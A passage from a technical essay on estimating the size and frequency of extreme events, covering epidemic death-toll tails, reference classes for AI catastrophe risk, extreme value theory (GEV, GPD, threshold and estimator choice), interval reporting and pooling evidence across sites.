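Cirillo and Taleb fitted a tail distribution to their list of epidemics, and Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, fitted one to a different set. Both report a shape parameter, ξ, which measures how slowly the chance of larger values falls. When ξ is positive, the chance of exceeding a very large severity x is roughly proportional to x^(−1/ξ). An epidemic ten times as deadly is therefore about four times as rare at Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 1.62, and about five times as rare at Marani and colleagues' 1.40.

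| | Cirillo and Taleb | Marani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 429 BC to 2020 | 1600 to 1945 |
| Epidemics | 72 | 395, of which 182 have a death toll |
| Epidemics still running | included | excluded |
| Severity | total deaths | deaths per 1,000 people alive, per year |
| ξ | 1.62 (standard error 0.52) | 1.40 |

The difference in ξ is well within the standard error, but the two estimates come from very different sets of epidemics. Marani and colleagues wanted to know how diseases behave when nobody can stop them, so they left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, and therefore everything after 1945. They also merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease. Their rule would combine the plagues that began in London and Malta in 1592, which Cirillo and Taleb count as two epidemics. Even for the same event, the 1918 influenza, Cirillo and Taleb use 58.5 million deaths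 and Marani and colleagues use 32 million.

The severity scales rank epidemics differently too. On Cirillo and Taleb's list, the plague pandemic of 1855 to 1960 killed 18.5 million people, about a third as many as the 1918 influenza. Measured by deaths per head per year, the influenza was about sixty times as severe as the plague. Deaths per year are the better scale for deciding how many hospital beds are needed, because a hospital fails when too many patients arrive at once.

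Population enters Cirillo and Taleb's analysis in two ways. They rescale old tolls to the present, so that the Antonine plague of the second century, with 7.5 million deaths among 202 million people, becomes 283 million deaths today. They also deal with a paradox. A ξ above 1 implies an infinite average toll, which is impossible when only 7.7 billion people exist. They therefore transform each toll Y into

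φ(Y) = L − H·log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll and H the world population. This stretches the scale so that H lies at infinity. They fit the tail to the stretched values and convert back. The average toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths comes out at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million for the plain average of the recorded ones.

Álvaro Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, doubts that the list can support a conclusion about the tail. It contains one new epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Corral attributes most of this difference to missing records, and found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that the list omits. Cirillo and Taleb had tested for gaps by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, but Corral notes that deleting cases cannot correct a bias towards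 large and recent epidemics. Corral also questions rescaling deaths to today's world population. The plague of Athens killed about 88,000 people, which becomes 13 million when scaled up from a world population of 50 million, but would become 224 million if the relevant population were three million Greeks.

Corral's estimate of the tail, however, hardly changed with the reference class. With a lower threshold than Cirillo and Taleb's, ξ was about 2.9 for the full list, 3.1 for the fifty epidemics from 1485 to 2000, which exclude the Black Death, and 2.8 after rescaling by population. The choice of curve mattered far more. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fits the data at least as well as the power law and has a finite average. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the average final toll is 21 million in the historical record,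 about 109 million under the log-normal, and infinite under the power law. Corral simulated epidemics from the log-normal and could not distinguish their statistics from those of the real ones.

Corral does not think the heavy tail is wrong. In the simplest model of contagion, a heavy tail appears when each patient infects one other person on average, and a society that intervenes as deaths rise may push an epidemic towards that point. Corral also grants that the power law is the more cautious choice and the log-normal still implies enormous risk.

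The two classes support different kinds of preparation. Cirillo and Taleb's list shows how severe an epidemic can be, but its gaps make it a poor guide to how often epidemics occur. They conclude that, as a precaution, policy should focus on extremes rather than expected averages. Marani and colleagues also estimate frequency, by combining the severity distribution from 1600 to 1945 with the number of epidemics that began between 2000 and 2019. They estimate that an event as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs once in 400 years, and one like Covid once in 59.

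The rate is the weaker half of that calculation. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses the version that Marani and colleagues corrected in 2023 and finds that a pandemic at least as severe as Covid comes once in 105 years. Its equation puts the 1918 level at about once in 800. The severity curve is almost identical in both papers, so nearly all of the change must come from the count of recent epidemics, which occurred in seven of twenty years in the corrected calculation. In 2021, Marani and colleagues gave an interval of 55 to 64 years for Covid, far below 105, but it allowed only for errors in the recorded death tolls, not for a different count of epidemics.

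Taking an inside view, which adjusts for the specifics of a case, also changes the estimate. Modelling suggested that without interventions Covid would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. Marani and colleagues applied this factor of eight worldwide and estimated a return period of 209 years for an epidemic as intense as an uncontrolled Covid. If climate and land use triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, the return periods fall to about a third.

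Glennerster and colleagues were sizing vaccine capacity, so they needed a definite answer. They capped severity at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, based on the highest credible toll for 1918, and estimated the expected loss from future pandemics at $712 billion a year. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from about $350 billion to more than $2.1 trillion. It makes sense to take severity from an age without vaccines for this purpose, because the planner wants to know what a disease would do if the vaccine were late. The same past cases would overstate the deaths to expect in a world that already has a vaccine.

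### Reference classes for AI catastrophe

Epidemics have a historical record, but no AI system has killed a large share of humanity, so any reference class for such a catastrophe has to consist of other things.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and measured each event by the share of the world's population it killed. Of the resulting 85 catastrophes, 17 killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, and all 17 were wars, famines or epidemics. Eleven of the 17 have occurred since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt estimated a 0.2% chance per year of an event that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years.

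Steinhardt found no case in which a new technology had by itself caused such a catastrophe, which counts against expecting one from AI. But catastrophes become global because they begin at that scale, or because something copies itself or coordinates many people. AI systems can copy themselves and act together, which makes them more like epidemics and wars than like earlier machines. Steinhardt expected AI to add ten percentage points to the 5% drawn from past cases, so judgement about how AI could cause a catastrophe contributed twice as much to the total as the past cases did.

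Freitas-Groff used many reference classes to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. The table gives the fifty-year figures for five of the classes.

| Class | Lowest | Weighted average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.005% | 0.06% |
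| AI systems so far, extrapolated from incidents | 0% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Products with serious defects | about 0% | 2.3% | 59% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Species that met a much more capable one | 0% | 6.7% | 67% |

Much of this spread comes from the analyst's decisions. For the species class, a weighted geometric mean gives 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean gives 6.7%. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate for the inventions class uses a standard starting assumption, under which n harmless inventions imply a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) for the next one. The estimate therefore depends only on how many inventions the compiler thought worth listing. A list of 81 threatening inventions gives 0.6%, and a list of seven gives 6.3%.

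Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no set of past cases is informative about human extinction caused by AI. They accept that some sets of past cases are more informative than others. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's next toss, and past drivers are a good enough guide for a car insurer. Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that none of these comparisons bears on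 either.

Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics connects the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones. Researchers have not established a similar connection between the frequency of minor AI incidents and the probability of extinction.

A good track record cannot show whose choice of reference class to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is always right, except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person is worse than a perfect forecaster. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, and months of argument changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that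 governments cannot use such estimates to justify costly restrictions to the public, and should prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates.

Many forecasters answer that people who refuse to give numbers still act on estimates, just vaguer ones. "Negligible" and "unlikely" mean different things to different readers, while 0.01% and 10% make it clear how much two people disagree. Using numbers also makes inconsistent beliefs easier to spot. For example, someone might put the risk of AI extinction at one in a million, give a 1% chance to an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a national power grid, and say that such an attack would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. The grid scenario alone then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. At least one of the three numbers has to change, and this would have been harder to notice if the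 person had used only words like "unlikely."

Freitas-Groff makes a similar defence against the charge of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the class that suits it. Some classes are still more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at several percent is probably relying on what humans did to other species, or on a short list of inventions.

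These replies justify writing the numbers down, but they do not make any of them accurate enough to multiply by a cost, which is the use Narayanan and Kapoor object to most. Their position also depends on an estimate, since they hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The objection is weaker for smaller surges, because misuse waves and demand spikes have happened before, and past jumps in other technologies offer some comparison for jumps in AI capability.

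### A procedure for choosing classes

A planner cannot remove the judgement from this step, but can make it visible and find out how much depends on it.

1. List the candidate classes before computing any frequency. Someone who has already seen the answers can usually find a reason to prefer the convenient one.
2. State the mechanism that each class shares with the surge ahead, and the most important way in which it differs. For a misuse wave, the shared mechanism might be attackers who use the same tools and earn money in the same way. Freitas-Groff does this with reasons for and against each class.
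3. Compute an answer for every class and report the whole spread. Whether to pool the answers into one number is a separate decision, which belongs with the use of outside evidence.
4. Recalculate the design level with each class left out in turn. If it hardly moves, people can stop arguing about that class.
5. Record who chose the classes, when, and what they stood to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worry about AI draws people into forecasting its risks in the first place. A company that has to pay for the safeguard has the opposite bias.

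A reader can easily try the fourth step on Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics by leaving out Covid and setting the design level at the death toll that at most one in ten of the remaining epidemics exceeded.

| Epidemics kept | Number | Design level, in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71 | 6.5 million |
| Without influenza | 64 | 6.5 million |
| Without those that began after 2000 | 61 | 7.5 million |
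| Without those that began before 1500 | 59 | 2.3 million |
| Without three in sixteenth-century Mexico | 68 | 2.0 million |
| All, rescaled to today's population | 71 | 68 million |

Including or excluding influenza, the class many people would think of first, does not change the design level, but including or excluding three Mexican epidemics changes it threefold. The reason to keep them is that at least one, smallpox, struck people who had no immunity, as a new virus would today. However, smallpox struck during the Spanish invasion and the other two under early colonial rule, conditions that a planner today would not expect to recur. Rescaling by world population raises the design level tenfold, even though Corral found that it barely changes the shape of the tail. Planners' time would therefore be better spent deciding whether to scale by world population than whether to include influenza.

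## Estimating the size of the next extreme

A list of 71 epidemics is long enough to show the death toll that one in ten exceeded. Most lists are too short to show the level that one surge in a thousand would exceed, so estimating it takes a model of the distribution's tail. Without such a model, a planner can still work out how likely the record is to be broken and how common surges larger than any yet seen could be.

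### The chance that the record falls

Suppose a company has nine years of data and is planning for the next five. If the years are interchangeable, so that any order of them is as likely as any other, the worst of the fourteen is equally likely to be any one of them. Five of the fourteen lie ahead, so the chance that the old record falls is 5/14, or 36%. For n past years and m future ones, the chance is

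m/(n + m).

Matsinos (2024), in *Extreme-value Statistics*, derives this as one case of a formula that also covers the second-largest value, the third-largest and so on. For example, the company has a 60% chance of seeing at least one year worse than its second-worst so far. To be 90% sure that a record will stand for the next ten years, a planner needs ninety years of data.

At Hook of Holland, the rule gives a 23% chance (30/130) that the next thirty winters will bring a higher level than any in the past hundred. The Delta Committee's estimate of 1 in 300 a year for the 1953 flood implies 10%, and de Valk and van den Brink's estimate of 1 in 900 implies 3%. The rule gives a higher figure because it uses only the order of the levels. It would give the same 23% if the 1953 flood had exceeded the previous record by 1 cm instead of 57 cm.

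The rule also fails when surges are growing, as DDoS attacks were in 2025, because the largest surge is then more likely to come in a later year.

The second calculation concerns a level that no surge has reached. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of producing such a surge, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be 3%. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate), which is useless here because both numbers are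 zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls the rule very accurate for large n, and Eypasch and colleagues give it for n above 30. For nine years without such a surge, the exact bound is 28% a year, while the rule gives 33%.

A hundred years without a level of 5.00 m at Hook of Holland therefore rule out only annual chances above 3%. Supporting the committee's figure of 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 years of tide readings. Neither calculation shows how far the next record will exceed the old one, which determines how high a wall must be.

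### Two ways to model the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers two ways to extend a record beyond its end. The older one keeps only the highest surge of each year and fits the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to these maxima:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

G(z) is the probability that a year's highest surge is at or below z. The location μ sets roughly where the yearly maxima centre, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail thins. If ξ is negative, no surge can exceed μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law at large z.

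The justification is a theorem that Fisher and Tippett found in 1928 and Gnedenko proved in general in 1943. If the maximum of a block of independent observations, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the block grows, that distribution is a GEV distribution, whatever distribution the observations came from. The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages, which tend towards the bell curve.

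The other way keeps every surge above a high threshold u and models the excess, the amount by which it passes u. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands showed in the 1970s that, under mild conditions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The probability that an excess is larger than x is then

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or exp(−x/σ) when ξ = 0. The ξ here is the same as in the GEV distribution, though the scale differs.

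Thresholds make better use of a short record, because a year with four large surges contributes four values instead of one, and a quiet year contributes none. But the planner has to choose the threshold and merge surges that belong to the same episode. Thresholds and annual maxima give similar results when there is plenty of data, but the results can differ when there is little. Patel and Schneider, in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, fitted both distributions to nearly 13,000 years of simulated rainfall and got almost identical return levels beyond a return period of about six years. *Determining return levels of extreme daily precipitation, reservoir inflow, and dry spells* (2023) compared fits to 10, 20 and 40 years of data from the Swiss Alps and found that the GEV distribution was more sensitive to short records and tended to give lower rainfall estimates.

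Both theorems describe a limit, but real blocks and thresholds are finite. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the bell curve as an example. Its limiting ξ is zero, but ξ approaches that limit so slowly that it is negative in practice. A fitted curve can therefore match the largest recorded values well and still have the wrong shape beyond them.

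### A worked example

To turn a GPD fit into a return level, let λ be the average number of exceedances of u per year. The expected number of surges above a level z in a year is then λ[1 + ξ(z − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Setting this to 1/T and solving for z gives the T-year return level:

z = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(λT) when ξ = 0.

Suppose a service's load has exceeded 100 in 12 separate surges over 6 years, and the fitted scale is 50. Then λ = 2 per year, and λT = 200 for the 100-year level. The table shows that level for four values of ξ, along with the typical size of the largest of 12 surges under each.

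| ξ | Median size of the largest of 12 surges | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 209 | 213 | 263 | 295 |
| 0 | 244 | 250 | 365 | 480 |
| 0.2 | 295 | 305 | 571 | 993 |
| 0.5 | 422 | 447 | 1,414 | 4,472 |

The 10-year levels for ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.5 differ by a factor of less than two, the 100-year levels by a factor of almost four and the 1,000-year levels by a factor of more than nine. Suppose the largest of the twelve surges reached 300. The chance of at least one surge that large is 20% if ξ = 0, 48% if ξ = 0.2 and 76% if ξ = 0.5. A surge of 300 would be unsurprising in all three cases, so the largest recorded surge is only weak evidence about which row applies.

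The standard error of ξ leads to the same conclusion. Under maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, it is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of exceedances. With n = 12 and an estimate of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.35, which is larger than the gap between 0.2 and 0.5. A conventional 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. If the scale stays at 50, the 100-year level ranges from about 200 to 6,000 across that interval.

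That range is only a rough guide, because the standard error formula assumes a large sample and because errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other. More data of the same kind would narrow it only slowly. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 144 exceedances, or 72 years at this rate, and even then ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.2 would be only two standard errors apart.

### How far a new record goes past the old one

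The GPD has threshold stability. If excesses over u follow a GPD, so do excesses over any higher level v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). A planner can therefore set the threshold at the current record and estimate the size of the next surge that exceeds it.

If ξ = 0, the scale stays the same however high the record is. In the worked example, the next surge to exceed the record does so by a median of 35 (50 × ln 2), and by more than 115 one time in ten. If ξ is positive, the margin grows with the record. For a pure power-law tail, the chance that a surge known to exceed r also exceeds c times r is c^(−1/ξ). The next record is therefore a median of 2^ξ times the old one, and one time in ten it is more than 10^ξ times as high.

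| ξ | Median factor over the record | Factor passed one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.40 (Marani and colleagues' epidemics) | 2.6 | 25 |
| 1.62 (Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics) | 3.1 | 42 |

In a service whose load has ξ = 0.2, a safeguard built to 1.5 times the record load would contain most surges that exceed the record. The same margin would be of almost no use for epidemics. A pure power law also can't hold at every size. At ξ = 1.62, one in a hundred epidemics that exceed the 58.5 million deaths of 1918 would be more than 1,700 times as large, killing over 100 billion people, which is more than the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb transform the death tolls to rule out such results.

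The factors apply only to quantities with a natural zero, such as deaths or data rates in terabits per second. Sea level is measured from a chosen datum, so a different datum would change both a reading of 3.85 m and its ratio to an earlier record. For quantities like this, the planner should work with the excess over a threshold.

### A test on 13,000 simulated years

These methods are hard to check against real floods because nobody knows the true 1,000-year level of any coast. Patel and Schneider instead used a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. Without continents, the climate is statistically the same at every longitude and in both hemispheres, so they could join 248 simulated years from 52 well-separated places into one record of 12,896 years. They treated the GEV fit to the whole record as the truth, then cut the record into short pieces and fitted each piece as if it were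 the only data available.

For the year's heaviest daily rainfall at about 40° latitude, the typical estimate from ten-year pieces was too low for every return period beyond about ten years. The estimates also varied widely, with the middle half spanning 13.0 mm for the 100-year level and 28.6 mm for the 1,000-year level. With thirty-year pieces, the 1,000-year spread fell to 12.8 mm and the typical estimate was only slightly low. With hundred-year pieces, that spread was 6.8 mm.

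With 50 years of data, the typical estimate was close to the truth, but a planner has only one record. Patel and Schneider found that an estimate from an individual segment of 30 or even 50 years could still miss the return level by about 20% in either direction. Those were also ideal conditions, because the simulated climate had no trend or slow natural swings and the data had no measurement errors.

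In that study, errors in the shape parameter ξ caused most of the errors in return levels. Where the tail was bounded (ξ below zero), short records made estimates of ξ too negative, so the estimated levels were too low. This happens because a short record rarely contains a value near the upper limit, which makes the limit appear lower than it is. In the few places where the tail was heavy (ξ above zero), short records made estimates of ξ slightly too large, and the estimated levels could be too high.

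The paper is inconsistent about what this means for rainfall. According to its abstract, records shorter than 30 years generally lead to substantial underestimation of both precipitation and temperature extremes. According to its discussion, return levels are inflated for heavy-tailed variables, such as precipitation in some places. Both statements can hold because they apply to different places. Rainfall extremes at 40° on the ocean planet were underestimated, while the overestimates came from places with heavy tails. In a more realistic climate model, with land and 500 simulated years, ten-year samples overstated rainfall extremes in parts of the tropics and slightly understated them at middle and high latitudes. The overestimates in that model were associated more with large year-to-year variation (a large σ) than with the true ξ. Short records therefore generally understate temperature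 extremes, but their effect on rainfall estimates varies by place.

Other work suggests that estimates for heavy-tailed surges will not reliably be too high. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated samples of 20 to 50 values and found that GPD fits tend to underestimate ξ and overestimate the scale. These errors partly offset each other, but estimates far into the tail still tend to be too small. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) likewise found that heavy tails can cause severe underestimation when analysts compute a rare event's probability from a distribution fitted to data. Patel and Schneider's overestimates came from GEV fits to yearly maxima, so the fitting method may explain part of the difference.

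Estimates from ten-year records can also be far off in real data. Sandbichler and Hell (2026), in *The data-driven extreme value distribution*, fitted GEV distributions to ten-year windows of five-minute rainfall from Austrian weather stations and compared each 100-year level with the one from the station's full record. About one window in five was off by more than 50%. Their own method, which uses every wet day instead of only the yearly maximum, was off by that much in fewer than one in fifty. But no station had more than 33 years of data, so the reference 100-year levels were themselves extrapolations. The comparison therefore shows that the new method is more stable, but it is weaker evidence that the method is accurate.

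Using all the observations also works only if ordinary events carry information about extreme ones. Sandbichler and Hell found that a related method, which assumes ordinary rain follows a Weibull distribution, underestimated the 100-year five-minute rainfall intensity by about half. Everyday DDoS attacks may come from different people and machines than the giant ones, in which case a model of them would predict the next record poorly.

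### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold leaves few exceedances and a large standard error, while a low one includes ordinary surges, which pull the fit towards the shape of the everyday distribution. In the worked example, lowering the threshold until 40 surges exceed it would reduce the standard error of ξ from 0.35 to 0.19. But if the added surges have a different cause from the twelve large ones, the estimate would be more precise without describing the tail that the planner needs.

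Belzile and Davison (2026) reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and compared them in a large simulation study. No procedure was best for every distribution, and many of the automatic ones chose the lowest threshold available. They also used the known true distribution to pick the threshold that gave the closest estimate of the level exceeded by one observation in a thousand. This threshold usually left the top 10 to 13% of the data above it. It varied from sample to sample, which suggested to them that noise in the estimators matters as much as the choice of threshold. They also point out that in most data the everyday distribution passes into the tail gradually, so there is no correct threshold.

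Still, they offer some practical limits. A fit needs at least about 20 exceedances, which the worked example does not have. The threshold should leave a smaller share of the data as the sample grows, so a fixed rule such as "the top 5%" is unsuitable. A plot can help as well. If the GPD holds above u, the average excess over a higher level v is

[σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ)

for ξ below 1, which is a straight line in v. The planner plots the average excess for many values of v and looks for the point where the line becomes straight. With a dozen surges the last few points of such a plot jump about too much to judge.

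Clustering makes these estimates less reliable. If the 805 attacks above 1 Tbps that Cloudflare stopped in the second quarter of 2026 were independent, an estimate of 0.2 for ξ would have a standard error of about 0.04. If they came from eight botnets, each with its own typical attack size, the standard error would be nearer 0.4. Belzile and Davison (2026) found that dependence between successive values had little effect on which threshold the procedures chose but caused large errors in the return levels unless the analyst allowed for it.

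### Choosing an estimator

Having chosen a threshold or a set of yearly maxima, the planner still has to fit the curve. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed values most probable. L-moments are averages of the data after sorting, with weights that depend on rank, and the method picks the parameters whose theoretical L-moments match those of the sample. The Hill estimator applies only to heavy tails. It takes the k values above the threshold u and averages their logarithmic distance from it:

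ξ = (1/k) Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

The Hill estimator has the smallest standard error, about ξ/√k compared with (1 + ξ)/√k for maximum likelihood. With twelve surges and ξ = 0.2, that is 0.06 instead of 0.35. The error is smaller because the Hill estimator assumes that the tail is a pure power law measured from zero, so adding a constant to every value changes the estimate. If the assumption is wrong, the small standard error is misleading.

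Belzile and Davison (2026) use summer rainfall at Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016 to show how wrong an estimate of the next extreme can be. They apply most of the threshold procedures to these data. One group of procedures mostly fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) by maximum likelihood, and another mostly uses the Hill estimator.

| Method of fitting | Estimates of ξ | 100-year daily rainfall |
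|---|---|---|
| GPD, mostly maximum likelihood | 0.07 to 0.24 | 108 to 125 mm |
| Mostly Hill | 0.20 to 0.51 | 48 to 348 mm |

The estimates of ξ in the first row differ by a factor of more than three, but σ compensates, so the 100-year level hardly changes. In the second row, the estimates of that level differ by a factor of seven, even though a 139-summer record has a 75% chance of containing at least one surge above the true 100-year level. Hill estimates from a low threshold were the worst. The Hill estimator is the least suitable of the three for a short record whose tail might not be heavy.

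Choosing between L-moments and maximum likelihood is harder. *On the uncertainty of long-period return values of extreme daily precipitation* (2024) drew samples of 25 to 200 from 2,346 simulations of the same year's weather in western North America. Return levels from L-moments varied less from sample to sample than those from maximum likelihood, especially in small samples, and the two methods gave similar best estimates. The paper does not conclude that L-moments are better calibrated, because estimates that vary less can also be more biased. Maximum likelihood has a practical advantage for growing surges, because the analyst can let μ or σ change with time or with the number of users. According to the paper, there was no known practical way to do the same with L-moments.

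The method of ordinary moments, which matches the distribution's mean, variance and skewness to those of the sample, can also do surprisingly well. *The Estimation of Probability of Extreme Events for Small Samples* (Pisarenko and Rodkin, 2017) compares this method with maximum likelihood on artificial samples from GEV distributions with known ξ. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in ξ.

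| Sample size | ξ = −0.2: maximum likelihood | ξ = −0.2: moments | ξ = 0: maximum likelihood | ξ = 0: moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.236 | 0.131 | 0.243 | 0.156 |
| 50 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| 200 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.056 |

Averaged over the tested values of ξ, the method of moments had a smaller error than maximum likelihood for samples below about 100. The tests covered only values between −0.5 and 0, on the argument that taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. The method of moments is less suitable for heavier tails on the original scale because it relies on the skewness, which is infinite once ξ reaches 1/3. It also tends to underestimate ξ near 0, which can lead to safeguards that are too small. With 20 values and a true ξ of 0, its estimate was too low by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.023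 for maximum likelihood. A planner who fears building too small might therefore prefer maximum likelihood, even though its estimates are noisier.

Studies differ on the best way to fit threshold data. Pisarenko, Rodkin and Rukavishnikova (2017), in *Probability estimation of rare extreme events in the case of small samples*, concluded that maximum likelihood is the best way to fit a generalized Pareto distribution only with more than 200 to 300 events. With dozens of events, they got the highest accuracy by matching quantiles, such as the median. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, maximum likelihood and probability-weighted moments (close relatives of L-moments) were more reliable than plain moments. Heavy tails probably explain why plain moments did worse there than in Pisarenko and Rodkin's test.

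For a few dozen surges with an unknown tail, it is sensible to fit by both maximum likelihood and L-moments and treat a large gap between the two fits as a warning. The warning is stronger if the estimated ξ is above 0.5, because Patel and Schneider found that maximum likelihood deteriorates there, as did Belzile and Davison (2026). *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) adds a penalty to the likelihood to make small-sample fits more robust. Like a prior on ξ, the penalty brings in information that the record does not contain.

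### Which interval to report

A single return level doesn't show how uncertain an estimate from a short record is, so the planner should report an interval with it. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is a poor choice, and Belzile and Davison (2020) call such intervals potentially "appallingly bad" for extremes. It extends equally far in both directions, but the record limits how low a return level can plausibly be, since some surges have already come close to it, and hardly limits how high it might be. The 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.9 m for the 10,000-year level at Hook of Holland has this fault, since it is symmetric about 5.0 m.

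They recommend profile-likelihood intervals instead. For each candidate return level, the analyst adjusts the other parameters to fit the data as well as possible and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. It can extend further above the best estimate than below it, and converting the level to another scale, such as a logarithm, converts the endpoints in the same way.

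One example is daily rainfall at an airport on the Venezuelan coast, which exceeded 27 mm on 142 days between 1961 and 1998. The estimated median of the highest daily total in fifty years was 148 mm, with a profile interval from 109 to 247 mm. A symmetric interval of the same width around that estimate would have ended at 217 mm. A refined version of the profile method, which had more accurate error rates in simulations, gave an interval from 120 to 261 mm.

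In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell on that coast in three days, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. At least one of those days must have brought more than 300 mm, which is above the top of both intervals. The intervals could still be right, because they describe uncertainty about the median of the fifty-year maximum, and the actual maximum exceeds its median half the time. Other statisticians fitted the yearly maxima up to 1998 and got a return period of about 18 million years for such an event, though more elaborate models gave far more reasonable estimates.

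*On the uncertainty of long-period return values of extreme daily precipitation* is compatible with this finding, although it seems to give the opposite advice. For maximum likelihood fits to small samples, the usual large-sample formula gave a standard error that was only slightly too small, while bootstrap methods, which refit the curve to many resampled versions of the data, greatly overstated the scatter. That comparison concerned the width of the uncertainty, and a symmetric interval with the right width can still be in the wrong place.

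The width of the interval also depends on which quantity is being estimated. When Pisarenko and Rodkin estimated the largest possible earthquake magnitude in three kinds of seismic zone, the standard error was larger than the estimate itself. For the largest magnitude in the next ten years, the standard error was under 2% for the median and under 3% for the 90% point, the magnitude that the largest earthquake has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. (Magnitudes are logarithmic, so the error in energy is larger.) The Dutch committee of around 1920 looked for the largest possible storm surge, and the largest possible value is the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

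For a safeguard with a planned life of thirty years, the corresponding numbers are the median and the 90% point of the largest surge in that period, each with its profile interval and recalculated for several thresholds. In the worked example, the median is 323 if ξ = 0 and 930 if ξ = 0.5, and the 90% point is 417 if ξ = 0 and 2,386 if ξ = 0.5. Which of these to build to depends on the costs of failure and overbuilding.

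## Adding evidence from outside the record

In the running example of a service with twelve recorded surges, the 100-year level could be from about 200 to 6,000. Waiting for enough new surges to narrow that range would take decades, so planners use evidence from outside the record. Using any such evidence requires an assumption that cannot be tested with only twelve surges, and the range narrows even if that assumption is false.

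### Records from similar sites

Suppose the twelve surges give an estimate of 0.5 for the shape parameter ξ, with a standard error of 0.43. Similar services with longer records have values of ξ that centre on 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner could ignore the other services, or assume that they all share one ξ. Partial pooling is a compromise that weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the squared error. The local estimate gets a weight of about 5.3 and the other services get 100, so

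ξ = (5.3 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1) / 105.3 = 0.12.

With the scale held at 50, the 100-year level falls from 1,414 to about 470. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the local estimate towards the group, which here has 95% of the weight. The service would need to record 225 surges, which would take more than a century at two a year, for its own data to have equal weight. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison services, as the table shows.

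| Evidence | ξ | 100-year level |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve local surges alone | 0.5 | 1,414 |
| With services centred on 0.1, spread 0.1 | 0.12 | 470 |
| With services centred on 0.1, spread 0.3 | 0.23 | 620 |
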